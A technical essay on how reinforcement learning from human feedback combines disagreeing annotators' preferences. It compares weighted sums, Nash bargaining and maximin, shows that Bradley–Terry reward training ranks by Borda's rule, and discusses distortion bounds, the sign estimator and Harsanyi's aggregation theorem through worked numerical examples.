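# Weighted Sums, Nash Bargaining and Maximin for Combining Annotators' Preferences

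## What is being combined when many annotators train one model?

Companies that build language models train them partly on human judgments. Once a model has learned to predict text, annotators (many papers call them raters or labelers) compare its answers to the same question and mark the ones they find better. Further training then makes answers of that kind more likely. Annotators often disagree, but the company wants one model, so it has to combine their conflicting preferences into a single objective. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups reach collective decisions, offers several rules for doing this, and three appear often in research on language models. A weighted sum adds up everybody's utilities with fixed weights. Nash bargaining, which comes from John Nash's work, multiplies people's gains. Maximin counts only the utility of whoever does worst.

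### From comparisons to a trained model

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps: train a model that can answer questions, fit a reward model to human preferences, and then optimise the language model against that reward model.

The best-known early example is InstructGPT, whose method OpenAI reused with small changes for ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors as annotators. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts (the text a user types), and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. For some 33,000 prompts, contractors then ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains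 36. Each pair became one comparison label, which records which of the two responses ranked higher for that prompt.

A comparison label doesn't record how much better the winner was, though some developers do ask annotators for this. Lambert reports that in early work at Anthropic, annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but the training still reduced each mark to a win or loss.

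The next ingredient is the reward model, a learned function that gives each response to a prompt a single numerical score. To connect scores with labels, researchers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If two responses have scores r₁ and r₂, then

P(an annotator prefers the first) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' labels as probable as possible. For each label, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the annotator's choice. If the first response leads by one point, the loss is 0.31 for a label in its favour and 1.31 for a label against it. The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. A score of zero therefore has no meaning of its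 own, which doesn't affect training but is a problem for any rule that multiplies scores.

In the third step the language model itself changes. Researchers treat it as a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the high scorers. The quantity to maximise is

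average reward − β × KL(new policy, reference model).

The reference model is the policy as it stood before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the strength of the penalty for that movement. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards responses that score well only because the reward model is wrong about them. The ideal solution under this penalty makes the new probability of a response proportional to its old probability times exp(r / β).

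When annotators disagree, that exponential can greatly amplify the majority's advantage. If two responses start out equally likely and differ by one point of reward, the higher-scoring one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other with β = 1, and about 22,000 times as likely with β = 0.1. So a pair on which annotators split 73 to 27 can produce a model that almost always gives the majority's response. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that flaws in how training combines preferences may look minor in the reward model and grow large once the policy optimises against it.

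RLHF is now one of several training stages. Lambert places it alongside imitation of good examples and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. AI models also supply much of the comparison data, sometimes by applying a written list of principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI, though human data is still used. Some methods skip the separate reward model and fit the policy directly to the labels. Preferences still have to be combined in spite of these changes. Somebody has to choose the principles, and Halpern and colleagues observe that a constitution is itself the product of aggregation.

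### Noise, taste and values

Nothing in the pipeline so far depends on who gave which label. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) trace this to RLHF methods' assumption that there is one ground-truth reward function and that human preferences reflect it, apart from noise. If that is right, disagreement is a measurement problem that more labels will solve.

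The Bradley–Terry formula does not distinguish noise in annotators' choices from conflict between annotators. Suppose 73 of 100 annotators choose the first response. The loss is then lowest when that response scores about one point higher than the other. It would be lowest at the same gap if all 100 people leaned mildly towards the first response and each chose it 73% of the time. But in the first case 27 people may object strongly to what the model goes on to do, while in the second nobody does.

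Agreement rates do not show which case applies. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered quite high for such a complex task. Ouyang and colleagues also said they had captured only the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly their annotators and researchers.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied why annotators disagree by going back to the individual labels behind the aggregated ones in two datasets. MultiPref has 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has 12,000 pairs with three to five. Even after the researchers set aside cases where everyone was indifferent or nearly so, annotators diverged on about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In the samples they classified by hand, the most common cause was length, as when a prompt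 asking whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift got one response of 356 words and another of 53. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref disagreements and 44% of those in HelpSteer2, while factual errors and broken outputs played a part in 14% and 24%.

This is good evidence against treating all disagreement as error, although the samples were small and the researchers agreed only moderately on how to classify them. It is weaker evidence that the annotators' values conflict. Preferring short answers isn't a mistake, but it is hardly a moral position either. Refusals on safety grounds are closer to a moral issue, and they were a factor in 16% of the MultiPref disagreements and none of those in HelpSteer2. The amount of moral conflict in a dataset seems to depend heavily on the topics of its prompts.

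Another possibility is that some annotators have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people gave answers without holding opinions, or formed an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind. They add that annotators may be answering different questions. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and both can be consistent. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) also lists ambiguity and subjective interpretation, along with plural values, as sources of disagreement.

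When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They conclude that checking the labels should come before combining them, which seems right for annotators who would answer differently next week. But removing an annotator is also a way of combining preferences, because it gives that person a weight of zero.

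### Utilities and welfare functions

Suppose the remaining disagreement is real. A language model can give different answers to the same question, so an annotator judging a policy has to judge a lottery over responses. The standard tool for that is expected utility. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if a person's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms, outcomes can be assigned numbers, called utilities, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. The axioms require that the person can compare any two lotteries, ranks them without going in circles, treats no outcome as so good or bad that a small enough probability cannot offset it, and never reverses the order of two lotteries when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third.

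Each person's utilities are derived from their choices. We can assign 0 to the response they consider worst and 1 to the one they consider best. If they are indifferent between a middling response for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of the best and a 40% chance of the worst, the middling response has utility 0.6. The 0 and 1 are conventions, and any other starting point and unit would describe the same preferences, so the theorem provides no way to tell whether one person's 0.6 is worth as much as another's.

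Real annotators fit this picture loosely. Lambert notes that preferences can shift as people label many examples in a row, and that the on-screen layout of the choices influences those preferences. In RLHF, a reward model's scores stand in for utilities, though they come from comparisons between single responses rather than choices between gambles.

When each annotator, or each group of annotators with the same preferences, has a separate reward function, a policy has an expected utility under each one, and the list of these utilities is the policy's utility vector. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (Zhong, Gao and colleagues, 2024) builds its whole method on this vector and gives an example of why the groups' labels must be kept separate until the vector exists. Half of a population ranks three responses in one order, and the other half ranks them in reverse. If the labels are pooled, every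 pair splits evenly and all three responses look equally good, but separate labels make it possible to see that both halves can accept the middle response.

A welfare function turns a utility vector into one number, which training can maximise. The weighted sum multiplies each group's utility by a fixed weight and adds the results. The Nash product measures each group's gain in utility above a starting level, called the zero point. It raises each gain to the power of the group's weight and multiplies the results together. Maximin makes the lowest utility in the vector as high as possible.

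### One hundred annotators and three responses

A small example shows how the three rules differ. Of 100 annotators, 70 form a majority and 30 a minority, and the members of each group have the same preferences. The prompt has three possible responses. Response A is the majority's favourite and the minority's least favourite, with utilities (1, 0) for majority and minority. Response B is the reverse, (0, 1). Response C is a compromise worth (0.6, 0.6), so members of either group would accept C in place of a 60% chance of their favourite and a 40% chance of their least favourite. Assume that the two groups' utilities are comparable and that each group's zero point is 0.

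A policy can also choose between answers at random. If it gives A half the time and B half the time, its utility vector is (0.5, 0.5), which is worse for everyone than C. Conitzer and colleagues point out that language models already respond at random, and that always giving the same answer to a controversial question may be unfair. If we plot the majority's utility on the horizontal axis and the minority's on the vertical axis, the vectors that policies can reach fill a triangle with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6). The sides from A to C and from C to B form the outer edge, where one group can gain only if the other loses. The example leaves out the penalty that real training would add for distance from the reference model.

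The table scores four policies under each rule, with headcount weights: 0.7 for the majority and 0.3 for the minority.

| Policy | Majority's utility | Minority's utility | Weighted sum | Nash product | Lowest utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0 | **0.70** | 0 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Always C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.600 | **0.60** |
| C 75% of the time, A 25% | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.625 | **0.613** | 0.45 |

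The weighted sum is highest at A, where the minority gets nothing. Mixing in some C lowers it, since the mixture's sum is an average of 0.7 and a smaller number. Maximin selects C, because no other point in the triangle gives both groups at least 0.6. The Nash product is zero whenever either group gains nothing, which rules out always giving A or always giving B. It peaks on the edge between C and A, at three parts C to one part A. No single response gives the resulting (0.7, 0.45), so only a policy that varies its answers can achieve it.

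The weights matter as much as the formula here. If each group had a weight of 0.5, the weighted sum would be 0.5 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.6 for C, and all three rules would choose C. Under the weighted sum, the choice of weights therefore decides whether the minority of 30 gets 0.6 or nothing. Zhong and colleagues give their groups equal weights and acknowledge that this is a normative choice.

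## What rule does ordinary reward-model training apply when annotators disagree?

Developers who use ordinary RLHF don't pick a welfare function. Given enough data, a reward model trained on everyone's pooled labels ranks responses by the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule that uses only how often each response wins. In general, this training doesn't maximise the annotators' average utility, which is the weighted sum with headcount weights.

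### Why the fitted scores follow Borda's rule

A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn rival. In the earlier example of 100 annotators, the 70 in the majority rank A above C above B, and the 30 in the minority rank them in reverse. Suppose each annotator always picks the response they like better and every pair comes up equally often. A wins 70% of its comparisons with either rival, so its Borda score is 0.7. C wins 30% against A and 70% against B, which averages to 0.5, and B scores 0.3.

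That calculation did not use the utility of C. If everyone valued C at 0.99 instead of 0.6, they would still rank the responses the same way and produce the same labels, so A would still come first, even though average utility would be 0.99 for C and 0.70 for A. Compared with C, A would give each of the 30 minority members 0.99 less utility and each of the other 70 only 0.01 more.

Halpern and colleagues give a short proof that Bradley–Terry training always ranks responses this way under ideal conditions. Assume that we know exactly what share of annotators prefers each response to each other one, and that the reward model can give every response any score it likes, independently of the rest. Write P(y ≻ z) for the share who prefer y to z, and σ(t) for 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), so that σ(r(y) − r(z)) is the share that the fitted scores predict. If we raise the score of y slightly, the training loss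 changes in proportion to

average over rivals z of [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)].

At the lowest loss this must be zero for every response, so each response's predicted average win rate equals its real one, which is its Borda score. Let f(t) be the predicted average win rate against the whole pool for a response with reward t, counting a response's comparison with itself as a tie. f is the same for all responses and always rises with t. Since Borda(y) = f(r(y)), a response with a higher Borda score must also have a higher reward.

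In the example, the fitted scores are about 0.58 for A, 0 for C and −0.58 for B, which predict that A beats C 64% of the time and B 76% of the time. Both predictions are wrong, but their average, 70%, is correct. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the trained policy would produce A more than 300 times as often as C.

Halpern and colleagues trace the key equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments, and credit Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell with restating the theorem for RLHF. With only two responses, the fitted reward model favors the one most annotators prefer, as *Differential Voting* (2026) points out, so Borda's rule can differ from majority rule only when there are three or more.

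Real reward models can't score every response independently, because one set of parameters produces all the scores. As a result, they can lose even the guarantees that Borda's rule offers. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that a reward model that is linear in fixed features of the text can rank y below z when every annotator prefers y. This can happen because the parameters that best fit most of the comparisons may get that pair wrong. The Borda theorem is therefore best read as describing the target of training rather than predicting the ranking of every pair.

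### Which responses get compared, and who counts the votes

Borda's rule and majority rule agree in the running example, but they can disagree. Suppose instead that 55 annotators rank A above C above B, and 45 rank C above B above A. A wins 55% of its comparisons with each rival, so its Borda score is 0.55. C wins only 45% against A but 100% against B, so it comes first with a score of 0.725, even though most annotators prefer A. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability over depth of support. Critics complain that the rule rewards bland responses.

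Without B in the pool, A beats C by 55 to 45. B is nobody's favourite, but including it changes the winner. This matters for language models because the pool consists of responses a model generated, which often include many paraphrases of one answer. Extra near-copies of B would raise C's score further. Halpern and colleagues report one remedy, from Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight in the loss to responses that have many similar ones in the pool. It still requires choosing how to measure the similarity of two responses.

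Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before they fit the reward model, treating the minority's labels as noise. Every pair then counts as a full win for one side, whether annotators split 51–49 or 99–1. A response's average win rate becomes the share of rivals it beats by majority, so ranking by average win rate becomes Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. With the 70–30 split, A wins two contests, C one and B none, the same order as before. With the 55–45 split, A also beats both rivals and finishes first, whereas Borda's rule put C first. Taking a majority vote before training can therefore change which response the model learns to give.

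### Nash learning is not Nash bargaining

Another method works directly from win rates and skips the scores. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, train a preference model that takes two responses and estimates the probability that a random annotator prefers the first. They then look for the policy π that solves

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that an annotator prefers a response from π to one from π′. This describes a game in which two players each choose a policy and try to win the comparison. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that neither player can improve on alone, and here the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against any opponent. In training, the policy generates one response, a blend of its current and original versions generates the other, and the estimated win probability serves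 as the reward.

The players in this game are candidate policies, whereas the parties in Nash bargaining are the annotators or groups themselves. The two methods can give very different results. In the running example with noise-free labels, 70% of annotators prefer A to each rival, so Nash learning gives A every time and the minority gets nothing. Maximizing the Nash product gave a policy that gives C three times out of four.

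Munos and colleagues illustrate their method with three responses and three types of people. Type 1 prefers the second response to the first, type 2 prefers the first to the third, and type 3 prefers the third to the second. Each type is indifferent about the other two pairs. If the shares are 30%, 35% and 35%, the majority preferences form a cycle in which the second response beats the first, the first beats the third, and the third beats the second. A reward model has to rank the responses. It scores the first slightly higher than the others, and a policy that maximises this score without a KL penalty always gives the first response. If type 1 became slightly more common than the other types, the policy would switch entirely to the second response. The equilibrium policy gives the three responses with probabilities 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30, which shift smoothly as the population changes.

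Munos and colleagues consider this equilibrium better aligned with the diversity of preferences. It is more stable, but its variety comes from the cycle in majority preferences. When one response beats every other by majority, the equilibrium puts all its probability on that response, however large the losing minority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) connects the method to a voting rule called maximal lotteries, which has the same property.

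Nash bargaining can't be applied to the three-type example. Someone of type 1 is indifferent between the first and third responses, and between the third and second, so any utility function would have to value the first and second equally. But this person prefers the second. No utility function fits these preferences, so there are no utility gains to multiply. Nash learning still works because it needs only the pooled win rates.

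### How much average utility can be lost?

Noise-free labels are the worst case for measuring how strongly people feel. Real annotators choose inconsistently, and probably more so when they care less. A common model gives each annotator their own Bradley–Terry formula, in which someone with utilities u chooses y over z with probability σ(η(u(y) − u(z))). Here η measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. If a person's favourite and least favourite responses are worth 1 and 0 to them, then with η = 4.6 they pick the favourite 99% of the time.

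At that level of noise, the example with C at 0.99 gives a different result. Majority members barely care whether they get A or C and choose A only 51% of the time, while minority members choose C 99% of the time. C wins 64% of its comparisons with A and has the highest Borda score. The noisy choices therefore carry some information about how strongly annotators prefer one option to another, but not all of it. If C is worth 0.75 to everyone, it still has a higher average utility than A, 0.75 against 0.70, but A has the higher Borda score, 0.62 against 0.60.

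In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measured how bad such errors can get. They define a method's distortion as the highest average utility any allowed policy could reach divided by the average utility of the method's policy, for the population where this ratio is largest. A perfect method has distortion 1. They assume utilities between 0 and 1, the noisy choices just described, and unlimited comparisons.

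If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η / 2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)).

This is 1.08 for η = 1, 2.34 for η = 4.6 and about 5 for η = 10, because the σ curve is steepest at zero and flattens out. Suppose that 5% of annotators value one special response at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 95% value the special response at 0 and everything else at about 0.022. With η = 4.6, the two groups' preferences cancel exactly, and every pair of responses splits 50–50. The special response has an average utility of 0.05 and each of the others about 0.021, a ratio of 2.34. But the labels don't show which response is special, and if there are many responses, a guess will almost always miss it.

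More labels of the same kind won't remove the distortion. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the analysis to distortion within each group in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. They note that with a larger η, annotators' choices follow their utilities more reliably but reveal less about how strong their preferences are. As η approaches zero, the unavoidable distortion approaches 1, but each label is then close to a coin flip, so it takes far more labels to learn anything.

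The table gives Gölz and colleagues' results for large η. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known method without a separate reward model, behaves exactly like RLHF in this analysis.

| Method | Policy free to move anywhere | Policy must stay near the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | Between about η and a multiple of η² | Can grow exponentially with η, or without limit for some ways of choosing pairs |
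| Nash learning | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least about η/2 | At least about η/2 |

Nash learning reaches the best possible bound because its policy wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility. Gölz and colleagues show that a win rate of at least one half limits how far behind in average utility the winner can be, and that limit is the formula above. The Borda winner only has to do well against the pool of rivals, so the proof has to go through the pool's average utility, and the same factor enters twice. With η = 4.6, this gives RLHF an upper bound of about 5.5 when the policy is free to move.

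The exponential result needs a more contrived case. Let 96% of annotators value responses a, b and c at 0.22, 0 and 1, while the other 4% value b at 1 and the others at 0. With η = 4.6, b wins 4.9% of its comparisons with c, and a wins 4.6% of its own comparisons with c. If c appears in the data hundreds of times as often as a or b, these comparisons determine the scores, and b ends up above a. This ranking does harm if the policy can't give c, because the reference model almost never produces it and the KL limit prevents the policy from moving there. The policy then produces b rather than a, with an average utility of 0.04 instead of 0.21. In a similar case with η = 10, the ratio between the two utilities would be in the hundreds.

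This shows that RLHF can fail badly when annotators compare responses unlike those the model can give, but not that disagreement alone causes the failure. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) found that the exponential loss comes from this mismatch in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, which shares an author with the original paper. When the compared responses have the same distribution as the reference model's output, RLHF with a cap on rewards has a distortion proportional to η, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Developers often collect comparisons on their own models' responses, so this milder result is probably the better guide to ordinary practice. Both are worst-case results, and neither measures how much utility any deployed model has lost.

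### Trying to recover the average

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) try to recover the ranking by average utility from ordinary pooled labels, a target they justify with Harsanyi's theorem. If utilities are linear in a response's features and the differences between compared responses follow a normal distribution, the standard fit produces a reward that points in the same direction as a weighted average of the annotators' utilities. Each annotator's weight is the average of p(1 − p) over all pairs, where p is their probability of choosing the first response. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the annotator is equally likely to choose either response, and about 0.01 when they choose one response 99% of the time. The standard fit therefore gives less weight to annotators with strong preferences.

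The proposed remedy, the sign estimator, changes the loss function. The standard loss depends on the size of the gaps between scores, while the sign estimator counts only how many labels agree with the ordering of the scores. This recovers the utilitarian ranking if people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, meaning that deviations of the same size in either direction are equally likely. Two responses with equal average utility then split the labels 50–50, and a response with a higher average wins more than half, so the majority's choice on each pair is also the one with the higher average utility.

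The result depends mainly on that assumption, which rules out the case that seems most worrying, a large group with mild preferences against a small group with strong ones. Aouad and colleagues open with such a case, in which 70% of people gain 1 from an option and 30% lose M. The standard fit favours the option no matter how large M is. But the option also wins about 51% of comparisons even when M is huge, so the sign estimator would favour it too.

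The sign estimator also did better than the standard loss in a simulation where symmetry didn't strictly hold. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini estimate how likely each of 200 "digital twins", profiles built from real people's answers to about 500 survey questions, was to prefer either answer in 43,834 pairs. They fitted utilities to these estimates, generated labels from them, and checked how well each method recovered the average utilities. With 200,000 labels, the angle between the estimated and true average utility vectors was 63° under the standard loss and 41° under the sign estimator. The share of pairs on which the estimate disagreed with the true average fell from about 12% to 8%. Sorting the simulated annotators into two clusters, with a reward model for each, also beat the standard loss, but by less, and three or five clusters worked worse than two.

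This is encouraging for a change that needs no new data, but the test population was based on a language model's predictions about people, and its members disagreed only moderately. The estimator's loss is also computationally hard to optimise exactly, so the researchers used a smooth approximation. The theory guarantees only that the error shrinks with the cube root of the number of labels, so halving the error can take eight times as much data.

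Another approach is to collect more data from each annotator. Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per annotator can't distinguish indifference from strong opposing preferences, which maximin and the Nash product would need to do. Under some structural assumptions, two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify the mix of preference types, provided the dataset records which labels came from the same person. Asking people to pick the best of three responses can also work. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how strong their preference is.

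## Why does Harsanyi's theorem lead to a weighted sum?

Methods such as the sign estimator aim to maximise the annotators' average utility, and the usual defence of that aim is a theorem from welfare economics. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, Harsanyi (1955) considered someone who evaluates gambles on behalf of a society. He proved that anyone who does this while following the expected-utility axioms and respecting the members' unanimous judgments must rank gambles by a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

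The theorem concerns lotteries over outcomes, such as a policy's lottery over responses. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out the assumptions, which in the core version are these:

- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the expected-utility axioms, so person i has a utility function Uᵢ.
- A social observer ranks the same lotteries on everyone's behalf. The observer's preferences also satisfy the axioms, so the observer has a utility function W.
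- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. Economists call this condition Pareto indifference.

It follows that there are constants a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every lottery p,

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b.

In RLHF, the social observer is the developer. The third assumption prevents the developer from having aims that no annotator shares. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, quote Harsanyi as saying that it excludes "the separate interests of a superindividual state or of impersonal cultural values".

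### A proof with a square

In the earlier example, response A is worth (1, 0), meaning 1 to the majority and 0 to the minority, while B is worth (0, 1) and C is worth (0.6, 0.6). We add a useless response O, worth (0, 0), and give it a social utility of 0, which only sets the zero point of the developer's scale. Let a₁ and a₂ be the social utilities of A and B. We want to find the social utility of C.

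On a graph of the two groups' utilities, the points O, C, P (0.6, 0) and Q (0, 0.6) are the corners of a square. A policy that gives A 60% of the time and O otherwise is at P, and one that gives B 60% of the time and O otherwise is at Q. Because the developer follows the expected-utility axioms, P has a social utility of 0.6a₁ and Q has a social utility of 0.6a₂.

The diagonals of the square cross in the middle, at (0.3, 0.3), and two different gambles lead there. The developer could toss a coin between C and O, or toss a coin between P and Q. Each group expects 0.3 from either gamble and is indifferent between them, so the developer must be indifferent too. The social utility of a coin toss is the average of its two results, which gives

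½ × W(C) + ½ × 0 = ½ × 0.6a₁ + ½ × 0.6a₂.

So W(C) = 0.6a₁ + 0.6a₂. If we use a rectangle instead of a square, the same steps show that any response worth (x, y), with x and y between 0 and 1, has a social utility of a₁x + a₂y.

This is Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof, which they illustrate by dividing fruit between two people. The most important step is the one at the centre of the square. When the developer tosses a coin between C and O, the groups do well or badly together, whereas when the coin decides between P and Q, at most one group does well. Both groups are indifferent between the two tosses, so the developer must be indifferent too. People who want each response to treat the groups equally care about the difference, so they will want to reject this step.

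The proof also needs a response like O. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that Harsanyi's version relied on a similar unstated assumption, that outcomes for different people can occur in any combination. Later proofs don't need this assumption, but without it the weights may not be unique. For instance, if all annotators had identical utilities, we could move weight from one to another without changing any ranking.

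On the graph, the points with the same social utility form a straight line, and all such lines are parallel. Lines further out have higher social utility, so the best policy is on the outermost line that still touches the area policies can reach. With the triangle of A, B and C, that line nearly always touches only a corner. If the weights add up to 1, a majority weight above 0.6 makes A the best policy, a weight between 0.4 and 0.6 makes it C, and a weight below 0.4 makes it B. A mixture of responses does as well as the best single response only when the majority weight is exactly 0.6 or 0.4.

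### What the theorem leaves open

Pareto indifference alone allows weights of any sign. A developer who maximised the majority's utility minus the minority's would satisfy it, because if each group gets the same utility from two policies, the difference is also the same. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (Mongin, 1994) shows that stronger conditions restrict the signs. If the developer must consider policy p at least as good as policy q whenever everyone else does, no weight can be negative, although some may be zero. If the developer must also prefer p whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers q, every weight is positive.

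Ordinary reward models can fail the first of these stronger conditions. With noise-free labels from 70 majority and 30 minority annotators, the fitted scores were 0.58 for A, 0 for C and −0.58 for B. A weighted sum gives the same scores if the majority has a weight of 0.58 and the minority −0.58. Both groups prefer always getting C (0.6 each) to getting A 55% of the time and B 45% (0.55 for the majority and 0.45 for the minority), but the mixture has the higher average score, 0.06 against 0. The mistake doesn't affect the final choice here, since always giving A scores higher than either policy. It could matter if something else, such as the KL penalty, kept the policy away from A.

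The theorem doesn't determine how large the weights should be, so even positive weights can be very small. In *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, d'Aspremont and Mongin obtain equal weights by adding an anonymity condition, under which the ranking doesn't depend on who has which utility. This condition requires a common scale. If we double the minority's utilities and halve its weight, the ranking of policies stays the same, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone fixes the units.

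Harsanyi accepted in 1955 that each observer would arrive at a personal set of weights. He later proposed choosing utility scales that make the weights equal, but Mongin and Pivato say no assumption of the theorem justifies this. His separate argument for equal weights is that a rational person with an equal chance of being anyone in society would choose to maximise average utility. John Rawls also had people choose without knowing their own position, but he rejected the use of equal probabilities to represent that ignorance and argued for maximin. Harsanyi's theorem therefore supports adding utilities but not weighting them equally, so it only partly justifies average utility, for which Aouad and colleagues cite it. Bargaining theory fixes the weights in a different way.

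### Scoring responses or scoring policies

A developer who trains on a single reward score in effect accepts the theorem's second assumption. Apart from the KL penalty, the value of a policy is the average score of its responses, which has the form of an expected utility. If the developer also wants to respect unanimous preferences between policies, the score must be a weighted sum of the groups' utilities.

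A developer who cares about the worse-off group could use response-level aggregation, scoring each response by the lower of the two groups' utilities or by their Nash product. Policy-level aggregation instead calculates each group's expected utility under the whole policy, then applies the formula once. We can see the difference if we replace C with a poorer compromise, D, worth (0.4, 0.4). With equal group weights and zero points at 0, the minimum and the Nash product give the same numbers in this example.

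| Policy | Expected utilities | Average of response-level scores | Policy-level score | Equal-weight sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | **0.5** |
| Always B | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | **0.5** |
| Always D | (0.4, 0.4) | **0.4** | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| A or B by coin toss | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | **0.5** | **0.5** |

Response-level scoring always selects D, even though both groups prefer the coin toss. No weighted sum selects D, because the favourite response of the group with the larger weight scores at least 0.5.

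The KL penalty weakens this result but doesn't eliminate it. With β = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, training on response-level scores produces D about 96% of the time and gives each group 0.40. Training on the equal-weight sum produces A and B 42% of the time each and gives each group 0.48. A and B are equally common only because their starting probabilities are equal, since the objective doesn't reward fairness. If the reference model gave A nine times as often as B, so would the trained policy.

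A post on the forum LessWrong, *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, treats the theorem as a constraint on any AI that acts for many people. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that a powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought longer.) The post assumes that the people and the AI all satisfy the expected-utility axioms, that the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers, and that everyone shares at least one preference. If so, a developer who adds a separate term for equality to the AI's goals risks a choice that everyone rejects, as with D. The post argues that equality is good only because people are averse to risk, which their utilities already reflect.

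This argument works against response-level rules but not against policy-level rules, because they give up the assumption that the AI's ranking satisfies the axioms. In the table, always A and always B both have a policy-level score of 0, so the rule ranks them equally. The independence axiom then requires them to remain equal after we mix each of them half and half with B. But mixing A with B gives the coin toss, which scores 0.5, while mixing B with B gives B, which scores 0. The rule therefore ranks the coin toss above both of its possible results. No set of scores for single responses can reproduce that ranking, because the coin toss would tie with A and B if their scores were equal and fall below the better one if their scores differed.

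Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber (2014) write that observers who want to be more egalitarian than the theorem allows must choose between "irrationality and paternalism". Policy-level rules are irrational in the sense that they violate an axiom of rational choice, and response-level rules are paternalistic because they overrule what everybody wants.

Less extreme rules than maximin can produce the same conflict. Mongin and Pivato give an example that scores each outcome by adding the square roots of two people's utilities, which gives some extra weight to the worse-off person. One lottery gives (9, 81) or (81, 9) with equal chances, and another gives (25, 64) or (64, 25). Both people prefer the first lottery because it gives each of them an expected utility of 45, compared with 44.5 for the second. But the rule ranks the second lottery higher, because both of its outcomes score 13 and both outcomes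 of the first score 12.

With many prompts, the policy-level approach may not need random answers. A comment under the LessWrong post describes two equally likely choices that affect two groups. The first is between results worth (0, 4) and (1, 1), and the second is between (1, 1) and (4, 0). If we apply maximin to each choice separately, we pick (1, 1) both times and each group expects 1. An equal-weight sum picks (0, 4) and then (4, 0), so each group expects 2. The comment offers this as an argument against maximin, but it only works against maximin applied one choice at a time. If we apply maximin to the average over both choices, we pick the same results as the sum, and each group gets its preferred result in one of the choices.

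### Is it rational to prefer a coin toss?

The economist Peter Diamond disputed the theorem's second assumption in 1967. Suppose that only one of two people can have a benefit worth 1. We could give it to the first person for certain or toss a coin for it. Total expected utility is 1 either way, so the two options tie under an equal-weight sum. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives the second person a "fair shake", and he concluded that a social observer need not obey expected-utility theory.

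Harsanyi replied in a 1975 paper that welfare economists have no special exemption from Bayesian rationality, and that an observer should meet the same standards as anyone else. Amartya Sen answered that this begs the question, because we use examples like Diamond's to test whether the axioms are standards of rationality. I find it hard to see how either side could win that exchange without appealing to intuitions about cases.

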